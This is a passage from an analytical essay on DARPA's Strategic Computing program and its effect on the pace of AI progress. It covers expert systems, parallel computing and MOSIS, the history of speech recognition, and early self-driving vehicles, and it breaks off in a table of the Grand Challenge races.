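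The budget also rose faster than DARPA could use it well. Ronald Ohlander, the program manager for AI, had his annual budget roughly tripled, and one observer remarked that he risked having more money than scientists. A 1984 law on government contracts limited what program managers could discuss with likely contractors. Paul Losleben, another manager, had twice the old budget but said, "I was accomplishing less because I had lost the freedom" to shape the work. Ohlander thought the extra money outweighed the paperwork. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) recounts that Congress then took $47.5 million from DARPA at the end of 1985, and that automatic cuts to reduce the federal deficit followed. Anyone using the program to measure what a large, steady increase can achieve has to allow for these interruptions.

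### Why expert systems did not scale

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis." A separate part, the inference engine, finds the rules that fit the facts and combines their conclusions. MYCIN, a medical expert system, kept the two apart, so programmers could remove the medical rules and use the "shell" for another subject. DARPA hoped to extend this idea into a general tool that would work for pilots, admirals and vehicles.

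Existing systems had up to about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second, while the plan called for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 per second. DARPA gave the job of building the general tool to two California start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Teknowledge delivered its software late, and the software could not combine all the abilities the company had promised. IntelliCorp's researchers got several components working but never connected them into one system. Both companies went back to building custom systems for individual clients.

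The first obstacle was writing the rules. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken 20 person-years. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,260 person-years, and someone would have to revise them whenever the facts changed. Better software tools could reduce the labor, but specialists still had to put into words what they often knew only from experience.

Rules can also conflict or combine in unexpected ways. A system with 475 rules has about 113,000 pairs that might do so, and one with 30,000 rules has about 450 million. Most pairs never matter, but programmers do not know in advance which ones will. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's research, wrote in 1992 that the field still had no theory of how to organize knowledge so that large systems would remain understandable.

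Faster computers could not solve either problem, because they could search a list of rules more quickly but not supply the everyday knowledge missing from it. Expert systems therefore worked best in narrow fields with stable facts. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used one to choose the right parts for customers' computers. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had argued that such successes came from clever programming for particular tasks, and that AI had found no general principle behind them. He ended support for both companies' general tools once their contracts ran out.

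AI researchers lacked a method for acquiring knowledge without people writing it down, and money for hardware did not provide one. Learning from data eventually did, but not in the 1980s. Doubling the expert systems budget would probably have produced more specialized products without bringing a general system noticeably closer.

### Parallel computers and shared chips

Parallel computing had better prospects because engineers could already see what was limiting ordinary supercomputers. Signals take time to travel along wires, so designers packed components close together, but this made them overheat. Using many processors, each near its own memory, avoids much of this problem. DARPA had paid for an early parallel machine, the ILLIAC IV, which worked but was expensive and very hard to program.

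Strategic Computing supported several competing designs for parallel computers. The best known was the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of simple processors. Danny Hillis developed it at MIT and sold it through a company called Thinking Machines. DARPA also backed Intel's parallel computers and university projects at Caltech and Columbia. Researchers showed that such machines could outperform conventional ones on suitable problems, and they found buyers for them. Thinking Machines later stopped making computers. Some observers believe this was partly because DARPA's support had shielded it from the market for too long.

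Many of these projects depended on MOSIS, a service that Kahn had started funding before Strategic Computing. Making a single experimental chip was too expensive for most universities because a factory had to process an entire silicon wafer. MOSIS collected designs by email, put many of them on one wafer and divided the cost. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern Branwen's 2018 essay on Roland and Shiman's book, says researchers could get a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. The service handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year.

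MOSIS is a good candidate for a program that sped up progress. It relieved a specific shortage, and Roland and Shiman concluded that no company could have run it as a commercial business. Students learned to design chips by making them, and researchers tried ideas that a manufacturer would have considered too risky. The designs included early versions of MIPS, a fast and simple type of processor, and the Geometry Engine, a chip for three-dimensional graphics. Without the service, large companies would still have improved their chips, but fewer people outside them could have tested a new design.

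### Did DART repay DARPA's spending on AI?

DART was a planning program that helped the American military move troops and supplies to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that its contribution to the war justified everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing. The National Research Council mentions a broader version, in which DART justified DARPA's entire investment in AI. Branwen quotes a 2002 article with an even broader claim, that DART paid back 30 years of AI spending within a few months. The article attributes this claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war.

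None of these accounts explains how anyone calculated the savings. DARPA spent about $735 million under the heading of AI from 1984 to 1988 alone, probably including Strategic Computing's chips and computers, and thirty years of spending would come to more. Savings of $735 million would be 1.2 percent of the war's roughly $61 billion cost. A program that improved the use of ships and aircraft might have saved that much.

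A proper estimate would compare DART with the planning software the military would otherwise have used. If an ordinary scheduling program could have found most of the same improvements, only the remaining savings would count as a return on AI research. Branwen adds that even if the claim is true, it might mainly show how wasteful the old planning was, or how little DARPA had spent on AI compared with the cost of a war.

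Even if DART saved billions of dollars, it may not have brought any other AI capability forward. DART is good evidence that DARPA's AI research produced something useful, but estimates of AI timelines should not rely on the claim that it repaid the whole investment until someone publishes the accounts.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers with humanlike intelligence. One of its main goals was automatic translation. American officials had watched Japan overtake their car and electronics industries, and DARPA used the announcement to win support for Strategic Computing.

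The Japanese project was civilian and had different managers, but it had similar goals and also relied on parallel computers and software that reasoned with explicit rules. It strengthened Japanese computer research but did not produce the promised intelligence. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. They credit this to many companies and programs besides Strategic Computing. Some of Strategic Computing's supporters thought Japan had been heading in the wrong direction from the start.

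This comparison makes it harder to blame Strategic Computing's failures on DARPA. The program had many management problems, including frequent changes of leadership and at least eight attempts to impose an overall scheme, yet a civilian ministry in another country missed the same target. Both most likely failed because nobody knew how to build general intelligence from rules. But because both countries took much the same approach, their failures are little evidence of what a billion dollars might have achieved with another method, such as neural networks.

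### Does the technology have to be ready first?

Roland and Shiman concluded that Strategic Computing "went where the technology allowed." Its managers set out to build machine intelligence, found that they could not, and turned to fast parallel computers, which they could build. Pentagon budgets then shifted the same way. Plans in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Chart Page* show spending on high-performance computing rising from $108 million in fiscal 1991 to $350 million in 1997, while spending on machine intelligence and robotics falls from $162 million to $143 million. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that Roland and Shiman's book is stronger on people and contracts than on engineering, but the pattern of results supports the book's conclusion.

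Branwen goes further, arguing that an agency as small as DARPA can rarely make a technology work before its time. At best, it can spot a field that is about to mature, fill gaps and move quickly. Expert systems failed because the method did not scale. Gallium arsenide, a faster alternative to silicon that interested DARPA's planners, never replaced silicon despite decades of commercial effort. Neural networks did not yet have the computers and data they needed.

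The personal computer is further evidence for this view. Kahn gave it little attention in his plan, but competition soon led manufacturers to spend far more on research than the billion dollars that went to Strategic Computing. Much of the growth in computing power that AI later needed came from this market, which DARPA neither planned nor controlled.

But it is easy to say whether a technology was "ready" once it has succeeded or failed, so the argument is useful only if someone can tell in advance. Schwartz did so for expert systems in 1987 by pointing to a missing principle. In 1983, however, speech recognition and computer vision both looked promising to DARPA, and only speech met its goals. An agency that waits for certainty will usually invest after private investors do, when its money makes the least difference.

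Readiness also depends on what earlier funders paid for. A field is ready when it has suitable machines, methods and trained people, and Strategic Computing supplied some of each. The National Research Council notes that the benefits of research may appear only after other technologies advance, and that projects which miss their goals can still add lasting knowledge. Strategic Computing's parallel computers led into the later high-performance computing effort. MOSIS gave chip designers experience and working prototypes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon continued to develop self-driving vehicles after DARPA canceled the original vehicle.

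Branwen accepts most of these examples and counts parallel computing as a major success. The remaining disagreement is about how long others would have taken. Every supercomputer manufacturer faced the same physical limits, and Japan was also building parallel machines, so DARPA probably brought practical parallel computers forward by one to three years. This range is a judgment based on how close the rivals were. DARPA's effect on the timing of general expert systems was close to zero. The effect of MOSIS depends on which later chip is considered. The Geometry Engine helped establish three-dimensional graphics hardware, and graphics cards later trained the winning image-recognition network of 2012. By then, though, the video game industry had its own reasons to make them faster.

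## Speech recognition: shared tests and shared data

Speech recognition was one of the few parts of Strategic Computing to meet its goals. In 1969, John Pierce, a leading engineer and research manager at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had dismissed the whole field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He compared the field's appeal to sponsors with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and wrote that most of its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers." Pierce had also chaired ALPAC, the panel whose report ended most American funding for machine translation.

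Pierce's insults rested on a serious complaint about method. He said that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment." Pierce also predicted that no machine could type whatever people said to it unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. That prediction was wrong, but DARPA's most useful contribution to speech recognition addressed his complaint about method.

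### DARPA's first program, 1971 to 1976

Larry Roberts started DARPA's Speech Understanding Research program in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Pierce. According to the National Research Council, Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow.

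The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Their systems had to understand connected speech, which has no pauses between words, and misinterpret fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Carnegie Mellon's group came closest. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977), by the group's leader, Reddy, describes how the group built a series of throwaway systems instead of carefully designing a single one.

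Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and the topic under discussion. When someone dictated chess moves, for example, it could rule out moves that made no sense on the current board. Hearsay-I got 45 percent of words wrong on average, but only 7 percent in chess. Dragon, which the graduate student James Baker demonstrated in 1974, replaced the modules with a single statistical model. In *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Baker (1975) reports that Dragon correctly identified 83 percent of 578 test words, but it ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I.

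Another student, Bruce Lowerre, built Harpy, which combined features of both. Like Dragon, it stored every permitted sentence in one large network, but it followed only the few most promising paths, which made it much faster. In 1976 Harpy handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words for a document retrieval task. It got 3 percent of words wrong and misinterpreted 5 percent of sentences, half the permitted rate.

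Harpy got good results on an easy task. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary, reports that it accepted speech from five people and got 91 percent of their sentences exactly right. The task was easy partly because Harpy's grammar allowed few possible words at each point in a sentence. Researchers measure this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a recognizer has to choose from at each step. The head of a rival group at IBM estimated the perplexity of DARPA's task at only 2, compared with 7 for IBM's first task. He seems to have confused DARPA's task with a later one about Navy ships, so the exact figure is doubtful.

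DARPA ended the program without the planned second phase. Nobody had settled the details of the final test at the start, so the teams and DARPA's managers could not agree on whether Harpy had passed. SRI and the System Development Corporation built a joint system that nobody ever tested. J.C.R. Licklider, a former adviser to Roberts, later said that the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it." The decision also came while George Heilmeier was demanding practical results from every DARPA project.

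The linguist Mark Liberman overstates the case when he describes 1975 to 1986 as a winter without American research funding for speech recognition. At a conference in December 1977, the Navy's Mike Curran said that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting speech technology (proceedings in Breaux, Curran and Huff 1977, *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*). Government and industry funding was rising overall, despite the end of DARPA's program. But Curran, who was promoting the technology, also acknowledged a shift from basic research toward engineering. Other sponsors seem to have replaced DARPA's money but not the long-term work it had funded.

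### IBM and Bell Laboratories

The most important long-term work continued at IBM, which paid for it itself. Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM's managers worried computers would soon be fast enough for every purpose and customers would stop buying better ones. Someone pointed out that speech recognition would use a great deal of computing power, so IBM set up a group in early 1972.

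Frederick Jelinek, who took over the group later that year, was an expert in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Only four of the group's original researchers knew anything about speech. The group treated a spoken sentence as a message that had passed through a noisy channel, and tried to work out the most probable original message. IBM's researchers went to DARPA's meetings but did not compete in the program.

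In about 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Its system, Tangora, had to learn each user's voice, and users had to pause between words. The group had promised IBM's management that the system would keep up with the speaker by 1984, and it did. IBM's researchers also worked out how to model each sound according to its neighbors, a technique that the rest of the field adopted. They taught their methods in public courses in Italy, at MIT and in Austria between 1980 and 1986.

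Bell Laboratories had worked on recognizing single spoken digits since the 1950s, long before DARPA took an interest. Its patents and IBM's were among the most influential in speech recognition in the 1980s. Smaller companies also worked on it, including Texas Instruments and Verbex, a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon. Many companies were therefore interested in speech recognition, but few were prepared to wait decades for a return, and Exxon left the business in the early 1980s.

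### How a hidden Markov model finds the words

The method that IBM and Baker used is the hidden Markov model. Given a recorded sound A, the recognizer looks for the words W that make this product as large as possible:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that somebody saying W would produce the sound A. The second is the probability that anybody would say W. Suppose that after "all ships in", the recognizer receives a sound between "port" and "court". The sound matches "court" better, with a probability of 0.02 compared with 0.01 for "port". But the probability that "port" follows those words is 0.03, compared with 0.0005 for "court". The products are 0.0003 for "port" and 0.00001 for "court", so "port" is 30 times more likely.

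The hidden Markov model provides the first term. It represents each word as a chain of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of each sound. Every hundredth of a second, the speaker has some probability of staying in the same state and some probability of moving to another. Each state also has its own probabilities of producing various sounds. The states are called hidden because a microphone picks up only the sounds.

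If one second of speech is divided into a hundred steps, with ten possible states at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different paths. The recognizer does not need to try them all because, in this model, what happens next depends only on the current state. It can keep the best path into each state and discard the others. At each step, it compares ten ways of reaching each of ten states, which adds up to 10,000 comparisons over the full second.

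For the second term, IBM counted how often each word followed the two words before it in a large collection of text. Many sensible three-word sequences never appeared, so a simple count would have given them a probability of zero. The group therefore mixed in counts of word pairs and single words.

A training algorithm starts with rough probabilities, estimates which states probably produced each piece of recorded speech, updates the probabilities to match, and repeats. Nobody has to write rules about pronunciation or grammar. More recordings give better estimates. Once researchers adopted the method, they were limited by data and computing power.

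### Where the method came from

The National Research Council credits the theory of hidden Markov models to Leonard Baum and J.A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon. Nelson Morgan, the head of a speech laboratory in Berkeley, traces the theory to government-sponsored cryptography research in the 1960s in *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* (Speech Technology, about 2002). Baker's thesis describes speech as a "probabilistic function of a Markov process", a term from the title of Baum and Eagon's 1967 paper.

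The most successful method in speech recognition therefore has a defense origin, but it came from mathematics for code-breaking, which would not appear in any list of AI grants. Without that work, speech researchers would have needed another way to train their models. They would probably have found one soon, since statisticians published a more general version of the training algorithm in 1977.

DARPA's role is less clear. James Baker and his wife Janet became interested in speech as students at Rockefeller University, which had neither speech experts nor suitable computers. They moved to Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA paid for both. Their approach was far from the mainstream there, because most AI researchers expected a machine would have to understand a sentence to transcribe it.

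But IBM had reached a very similar approach. Baker's thesis describes an IBM system that searched for the most probable sequence of words. IBM hired both Bakers around the time they finished their doctorates, so the two lines of work were separate for only two or three years. In the chance-discovery model, two groups finding the same idea so close together suggests that the idea would have arrived soon anyway without either one.

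DARPA's program also nearly dropped the statistical method. Harpy kept Dragon's network but removed the probabilities of moving between states, and Reddy wrote in 1977 that Carnegie Mellon's later systems did not use the Markov model. Alspector and Dietterich present Harpy as a successor that adopted Dragon's approach, which is only partly true. When DARPA's funding ended, the strongest group still developing the full statistical method was at IBM.

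### Common evaluation under Charles Wayne

DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. After the quarrel over Harpy, managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Charles Wayne, a program manager, built the program around these tests from about 1986. Liberman, who helped create the field's main data archive, argues that no other kind of speech program could have won American funding at the time, because sponsors still remembered Pierce's criticism.

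In a common evaluation, all teams do the same task with the same data and receive the same kind of score. DARPA's worked like this:

1. DARPA and the researchers chose a task, such as transcribing spoken questions about Navy ships.
2. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts for training its system.
3. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), kept separate recordings for the test, which no team had heard.
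4. Each team ran its system on the test recordings, and the bureau scored the results by word error rate.
5. The teams met to compare scores and explain their methods.

The word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the machine writes "show small ships in gulf today". It has substituted "small" for "all", deleted "the" and inserted "today". That makes three errors in six words, or 50 percent. A researcher who counted only correct words could report 67 percent accuracy for the same output, because four of the six are right, so results were hard to compare until everyone used one measure.

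Hidden test data prevents a more serious kind of self-deception. A team that keeps adjusting its system on the same recordings will eventually fit their quirks, and its score will improve even if the system does no better on new speech. Testing on new recordings each year removes these false gains. This answered much of Pierce's criticism, because researchers could now measure the effect of a change in method and other laboratories could check the result.

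Some researchers complained that the tests were like being back in first grade. But once they had the data and the scoring method, they could run the same test on their own machines, and teams that had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Laboratories without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. By paying for the recordings and the scoring, DARPA therefore influenced research that other sponsors funded, which suggests additionality above 1.

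Companies had good reasons not to provide the data themselves. IBM paid for a collection of grammatically analyzed sentences from the University of Lancaster in 1987, but for its own use. Jelinek visited DARPA the same year to ask for a large public collection of American language data. He explains that IBM was a poor choice to run it because owners of texts and recordings would have charged such a rich company too much. Wayne organized the effort, which became the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania.

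This is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without DARPA's funding. IBM, the best-funded private group in the field, wanted a shared collection of data and could have afforded to build one, but asked DARPA to do it instead. A company that pays for shared data also helps its competitors, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Britain was assembling a national collection of text at the time, and Europe later set up its own organization to distribute language data. The United States would probably have had something similar eventually, but not through IBM alone.

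### Error rates on easier and harder tasks

Scores from different decades are hard to compare because the tasks changed. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) charts DARPA's tests from 1988 to 2006. The first tests used sentences read aloud from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which later grew to 5,000 and 20,000. Later tests used news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Whenever systems did well on one task, DARPA introduced a harder one.

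| Year | System and task | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Hearsay-I, several small tasks | 45% |
| 1974 | Dragon, vocabularies of 24 to 194 words | 17% |
| 1976 | Harpy, 1,011 words, five known speakers | 3% |
| About 2002 | Best systems, telephone conversations | 25 to 30% |

The Dragon figure leaves out inserted words. The last row describes strangers talking by telephone about a suggested topic, with interruptions and half-finished sentences, so its error rate does not mean that the field had returned to its performance of the early 1970s. Speech Technology reports that error rates on simpler tasks were about ten times lower, which would be around 3 percent. In 26 years, the field had gone from a 3 percent error rate on a narrow task with five cooperative speakers to about the same rate on much broader tasks.

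Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx reached an early milestone in 1987, when it recognized continuous speech from people it had not been trained on. A later version had the best score in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. Sphinx used hidden Markov models, so by then the university had returned to the method Baker tried there in 1974.

Janet Baker, Li Deng and colleagues (2009), in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, call DARPA's support, workshops and evaluations "essential to today's system developments." Several of them had done DARPA-funded work, so they were hardly neutral. They also credit cheaper computing, which DARPA did not control, with letting researchers finish a meaningful experiment in less than a day. Without it, frequent testing would have been impossible, however good the shared data was.

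### Dictation on a personal computer

Dictation software is a good test of how much DARPA's money affected a commercial product. The Bakers' program at IBM had a 1,000-word vocabulary and took about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979, frustrated that IBM would not sell simpler systems, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The company supported itself with custom projects, early products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. In July 1997, Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a competing product in August.

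Computing power explains much of this date. If a sentence lasts five seconds, a program that takes an hour to transcribe it is 720 times too slow. With computers doubling in speed every two years, closing that gap would take 19 years, from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. The match is partly luck, because IBM's program ran on a mainframe and the 1997 products had far larger vocabularies and better software. But the Bakers began building their product only in late 1993, when they saw that desktop computers would soon be fast enough. Huang and colleagues, who include James Baker, attribute the product's success less to new algorithms than to simplifying existing ones to run on ordinary machines.

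IBM needed a crash program to follow Dragon so quickly, so it might have taken another year or two without that competition. DARPA's contracts may have kept Dragon in business, but they could not have brought its product forward by much, because computers of the early 1990s were too slow. A reasonable estimate is that DARPA sped up dictation software by up to three years, and probably by about one. This is a judgment based on how close IBM was to its own product and how fast computers were improving.

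### The funding dip and the turn to neural networks

DARPA's speech funding fell in the late 1990s. "Speech Technology" suggests that exaggerated claims had persuaded people that the problem was solved. Companies were making money from dictation and telephone menus, but they were cutting long-term research too. Morgan's laboratory depended on public grants, which gave him a reason to emphasize the gap, but the error rates on conversational speech support his view. Commercial success did not bring private funding for problems that products could avoid.

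In 2002 DARPA began a program called EARS to cut the error rate on telephone conversations from 25 or 30 percent to 5 or 6 percent within five years. Microsoft and IBM reached about that level on a standard set of conversations only in 2016 and 2017, using neural networks. EARS also paid for some approaches that differed radically from existing systems, so DARPA apparently recognized that its regular tests might not encourage them.

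Between about 2009 and 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft showed that deep neural networks could greatly reduce speech recognition errors. IBM and Google soon adopted this approach. At first, the networks replaced only the part of a hidden Markov model that matches states with sounds, so companies could reuse decades of earlier work in the rest of the system.

The Toronto group's funding came mainly from Canada, and the companies paid for their own research, so this advance did not depend on a DARPA speech program. DARPA's earlier work still made it easier to see that the networks were better. Every speech laboratory knew what a good score was on Switchboard, a shared collection of telephone conversations, so a large improvement there was hard to dismiss. Companies then pulled ahead using their own data, from billions of search queries and voice recordings. In 2017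 industry fully funded the annual Jelinek speech and language workshop, which had previously relied partly on government money.

### Did common evaluation narrow the field?

Yearly tests may have narrowed research by rewarding small improvements to whatever already worked. A laboratory that expects a test in six months has little reason to persist with a new method that still performs worse than a well-tuned old one. Hidden Markov models still dominated speech recognition in 2009, more than 30 years after their introduction, although several groups had tried neural networks in the meantime.

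The tests do not explain all of this. IBM, which chose its own goals, also stayed with hidden Markov models. Early neural networks had small data sets and slow computers, so they might have lost under any funding system. Once neural networks were clearly better, researchers switched to them within a few years and used the established test sets to show why. A fixed goal does not always exclude outsiders either. Dragon grew out of a program that set strict targets but let teams choose their own methods.

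The strongest evidence of harm would be a group that had a promising neural network in the 1990s and gave it up because of DARPA's tests. No such group appears in the histories of the field, though it would have left little trace. DARPA's evaluations may have kept attention on the older method and delayed neural speech recognition by a year or two. They may also have brought it forward by about as much, because shared data made the networks easier to train and compare. It is not clear which effect was larger.

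### How many years did DARPA save?

DARPA's program of 1971 to 1976 probably brought statistical speech recognition forward by less than a year, and by two years at most, because IBM had the people, the computers and nearly the same method. Without both that program and the Pentagon's code-breaking research of the 1960s, the delay would have been perhaps two years, with a range of zero to four, because the training algorithm would have had to come from somewhere else.

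The evaluations had a larger effect, mainly on recognizing ordinary conversation from many speakers. The steady-progress formula can roughly estimate this effect. From 1986 to about 2001, nearly every important group used the shared data and tests. If research had been 20 percent slower without them, the field would have fallen three years behind over those 15 years. A 10 percent slowdown would have put it a year and a half behind, and a 40 percent slowdown six years. These percentages are judgments, because no comparable field had the same computers and methods but lacked common tests.

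The low end is plausible if AT&T, IBM and European governments would have agreed on shared collections by the early 1990s. The high end is plausible only if they would have kept their data private for most of the period and each laboratory had reported scores that nobody else could check. IBM's request to DARPA in 1987 makes a long delay more believable, but it also shows that the largest private laboratory already wanted shared data. Three years is a reasonable middle estimate of the delay in reaching the 2002 level of conversational speech recognition.

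## Self-driving vehicles: demonstrations and prize races

DARPA's speech tests let laboratories without a contract compare their results with those of laboratories that had one. In 2004 the agency also let outsiders compete in self-driving vehicles, offering $1 million for one that could cross the Mojave Desert by itself. By then DARPA had been funding such vehicles for twenty years, and a German group had driven one through ordinary highway traffic without American money. Many people nevertheless date the self-driving car industry from the 2004 race and the two that followed.

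### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's first attempt at a self-driving vehicle was the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), one of the three military applications of Strategic Computing. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built it, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. The plan called for 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The Army was supposed to be the customer, but it saw no need for a robotic vehicle and did not help pay for one.

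The ALV had eight wheels and a fiberglass shelter full of computers. A color camera on top recorded the road ahead. The software combined the red, green and blue values of each point in the picture to determine whether the point was road. It then found the center of the road and steered along it. A laser scanner measured distances up to 20 meters ahead and produced a new depth picture twice a second. The software assumed the ground was flat and treated any cluster of points well above it as an obstacle.

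Engineers had to adjust the color rule by hand for different roads and conditions. A change in the light could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next, and the edge of a shadow often stood out more clearly than the edge of the road. Off the road, the ground was not flat, and a dense bush looked as solid as a rock in the scanner data, even though the vehicle could have pushed through it.

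In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the ALV covered about a kilometer at walking pace. By 1987 it could reach 20 km/h on a road. That August it made the first cross-country drive guided by its own sensors, and over the next year it completed about three-quarters of its off-road runs at 3.5 to 5 km/h. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. The National Research Council notes that the staff chose routes with no obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, so these results are weak evidence of how it would have done on unfamiliar ground.

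According to a history by the Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund research, DARPA moved the first demonstration forward by six months and scheduled another for that November. Preparing for a demonstration could take half a year, so Martin Marietta was nearly always getting ready for the next one. It once ran 400 tests in two months. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but failed in a parking lot. University researchers were supposed to try out new ideas on the vehicle but got little time with it. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the company was "shopping" for existing techniques to put on a show.

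Speech researchers also had regular deadlines, but DARPA tested their systems on recordings no team had heard. Martin Marietta could practice on the road used for its demonstrations, so a fix that worked only on that road still counted as success.

The first phase cost more than $13 million. DARPA dropped the demonstrations at the end of 1987 and canceled the program in April 1988. The ALV did bring money to the research behind it. DARPA's annual computer vision budget rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing began.

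### Navlab

Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's program manager for AI, had doubted early on that a company with demonstrations to pass would take risks on new methods. He arranged for Carnegie Mellon to build its own test vehicle, Navlab. Funding began in early 1986, with $1.2 million for the first two vehicles. Researchers could ride inside and fix errors as they drove. They had no yearly speed targets, so they could work on accurate but slow methods and wait for faster computers.

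The most important result was ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, described in 1988. It took in a camera image and put out a steering direction. It learned by comparing its own choice with a human driver's on the same stretch of road, so nobody had to program in what a road looked like. ALVINN raised the speed of American road-following from 20 km/h in 1988 to more than 80 km/h in 1991, but it still depended heavily on what it had seen in training. One network trained on a road with tall grass on both sides had trouble after the grass was cut and turned brown.

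In 1995 a Navlab vehicle running a newer program by Pomerleau steered itself for 98 percent of a trip from Washington to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. The program failed at night on a stretch of fresh asphalt in Kansas that had no painted lines.

Navlab achieved more than the ALV for less money, but the comparison favors Navlab, which had several more years and much faster computers. Through Navlab, DARPA's main vision program also funded one of the first practical uses of neural networks, shortly before the agency's dedicated neural network program began, so DARPA's funding did not always work against neural networks.

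### Driving in Europe

Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer in Munich, started working on self-driving vehicles in the late 1970s. In Dickmanns (2015), *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, he recalls that he and the American groups each thought they were the only ones working on the problem until they met at a NATO workshop in Sicily in 1984.

Dickmanns chose the autobahn because it was simple, with no crossroads or pedestrians and with curves that follow standard mathematical shapes. His program kept a running estimate of the road's curvature and the vehicle's position in the lane. From these it predicted where the lane edges should appear in the next picture, searched only there, and used any error in the prediction to correct the estimate. An early version examined up to six small windows that together covered about a tenth of the picture, so it could process ten or more pictures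 per second on cheap microprocessors. Most other groups needed many seconds or even minutes per picture.

By 1987 his five-ton van could drive at close to 100 km/h on a stretch of autobahn that had not yet opened. The ALV's top speed that year was 20 km/h, but its task was harder. The National Research Council points out that shadows, puddles and dirt could confuse the German van, and that it had no obstacle detection.

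The money came from Germany's research ministry, its national science foundation and, from 1986, the carmaker Daimler-Benz. None of it was American defense money, but some was military. Dickmanns taught at the university of the German armed forces, whose start-up funds bought his simulator and the van. Because the van had a military license plate, he could test it in public traffic from 1992 without a civilian permit. His work is good evidence of what could happen without DARPA, but weaker evidence of what would happen without any military support.

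From 1987 Dickmanns's group belonged to Prometheus, a joint research program of European carmakers and universities. The University of Portsmouth, which took part, puts the program's funding at €749 million. Many accounts give this figure in nearly the same words, so it probably has a single origin. The money covered research on road traffic in general, and Dickmanns writes that senior managers in the car industry did not accept autonomous driving as an official goal until 1991. The total is therefore not what his cars cost.

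In 1994 two Mercedes sedans with his system drove more than 1,000 km on busy highways around Paris, at up to 130 km/h. They tracked other vehicles and changed lanes after a safety driver agreed. The following year one of them drove from Munich to Denmark and back, 1,758 km according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The car drove itself for about 95 percent of the distance it attempted. It failed at construction sites because its black-and-white cameras could not distinguish the temporary yellow lines used in Germany from the white lines they were painted over.

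| Program | Known spending | Best driving record |
|---|---|---|
| ALV, 1984–1988 | Over $13 million for the first phase | 20 km/h on roads, up to 5 km/h across country |
| Navlab, from 1986 | $1.2 million for the first two vehicles | Steering for 98% of a cross-country trip (1995) |
| Prometheus, 1987–1995 | €749 million for all its traffic research | Steering and speed control for 95% of a long highway trip (1995) |

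Two groups that did not know of each other reached similar results within a few years, so someone would have built a car that could follow a highway at about the same time without DARPA. American defense money probably brought this capability forward by less than two years, and perhaps not at all.

But Europe did not turn its lead into a driverless service. *German Carmakers Have Surrendered the Future*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Changing Lanes, attributes this to a lack of commercial demand. Cost was surely part of the reason, since in 1994 the experimental vision system was still more expensive than the Mercedes it was installed in.

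### The three races

Congress set a goal in its fiscal 2001 defense bill of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, according to Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation*. DARPA responded with the Grand Challenge. The table combines figures from DARPA (2014) and other accounts of the races.

| Year | Course | Teams at an early stage | Starters | Finishers | First prize |
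|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 106 | 15 | 0 | $1 million, unclaimed |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 195 | 23 | 5 | $2 million |
| 2007 | 60 miles of streets in a mock city | 53 | 11 | 6 | $2 million |

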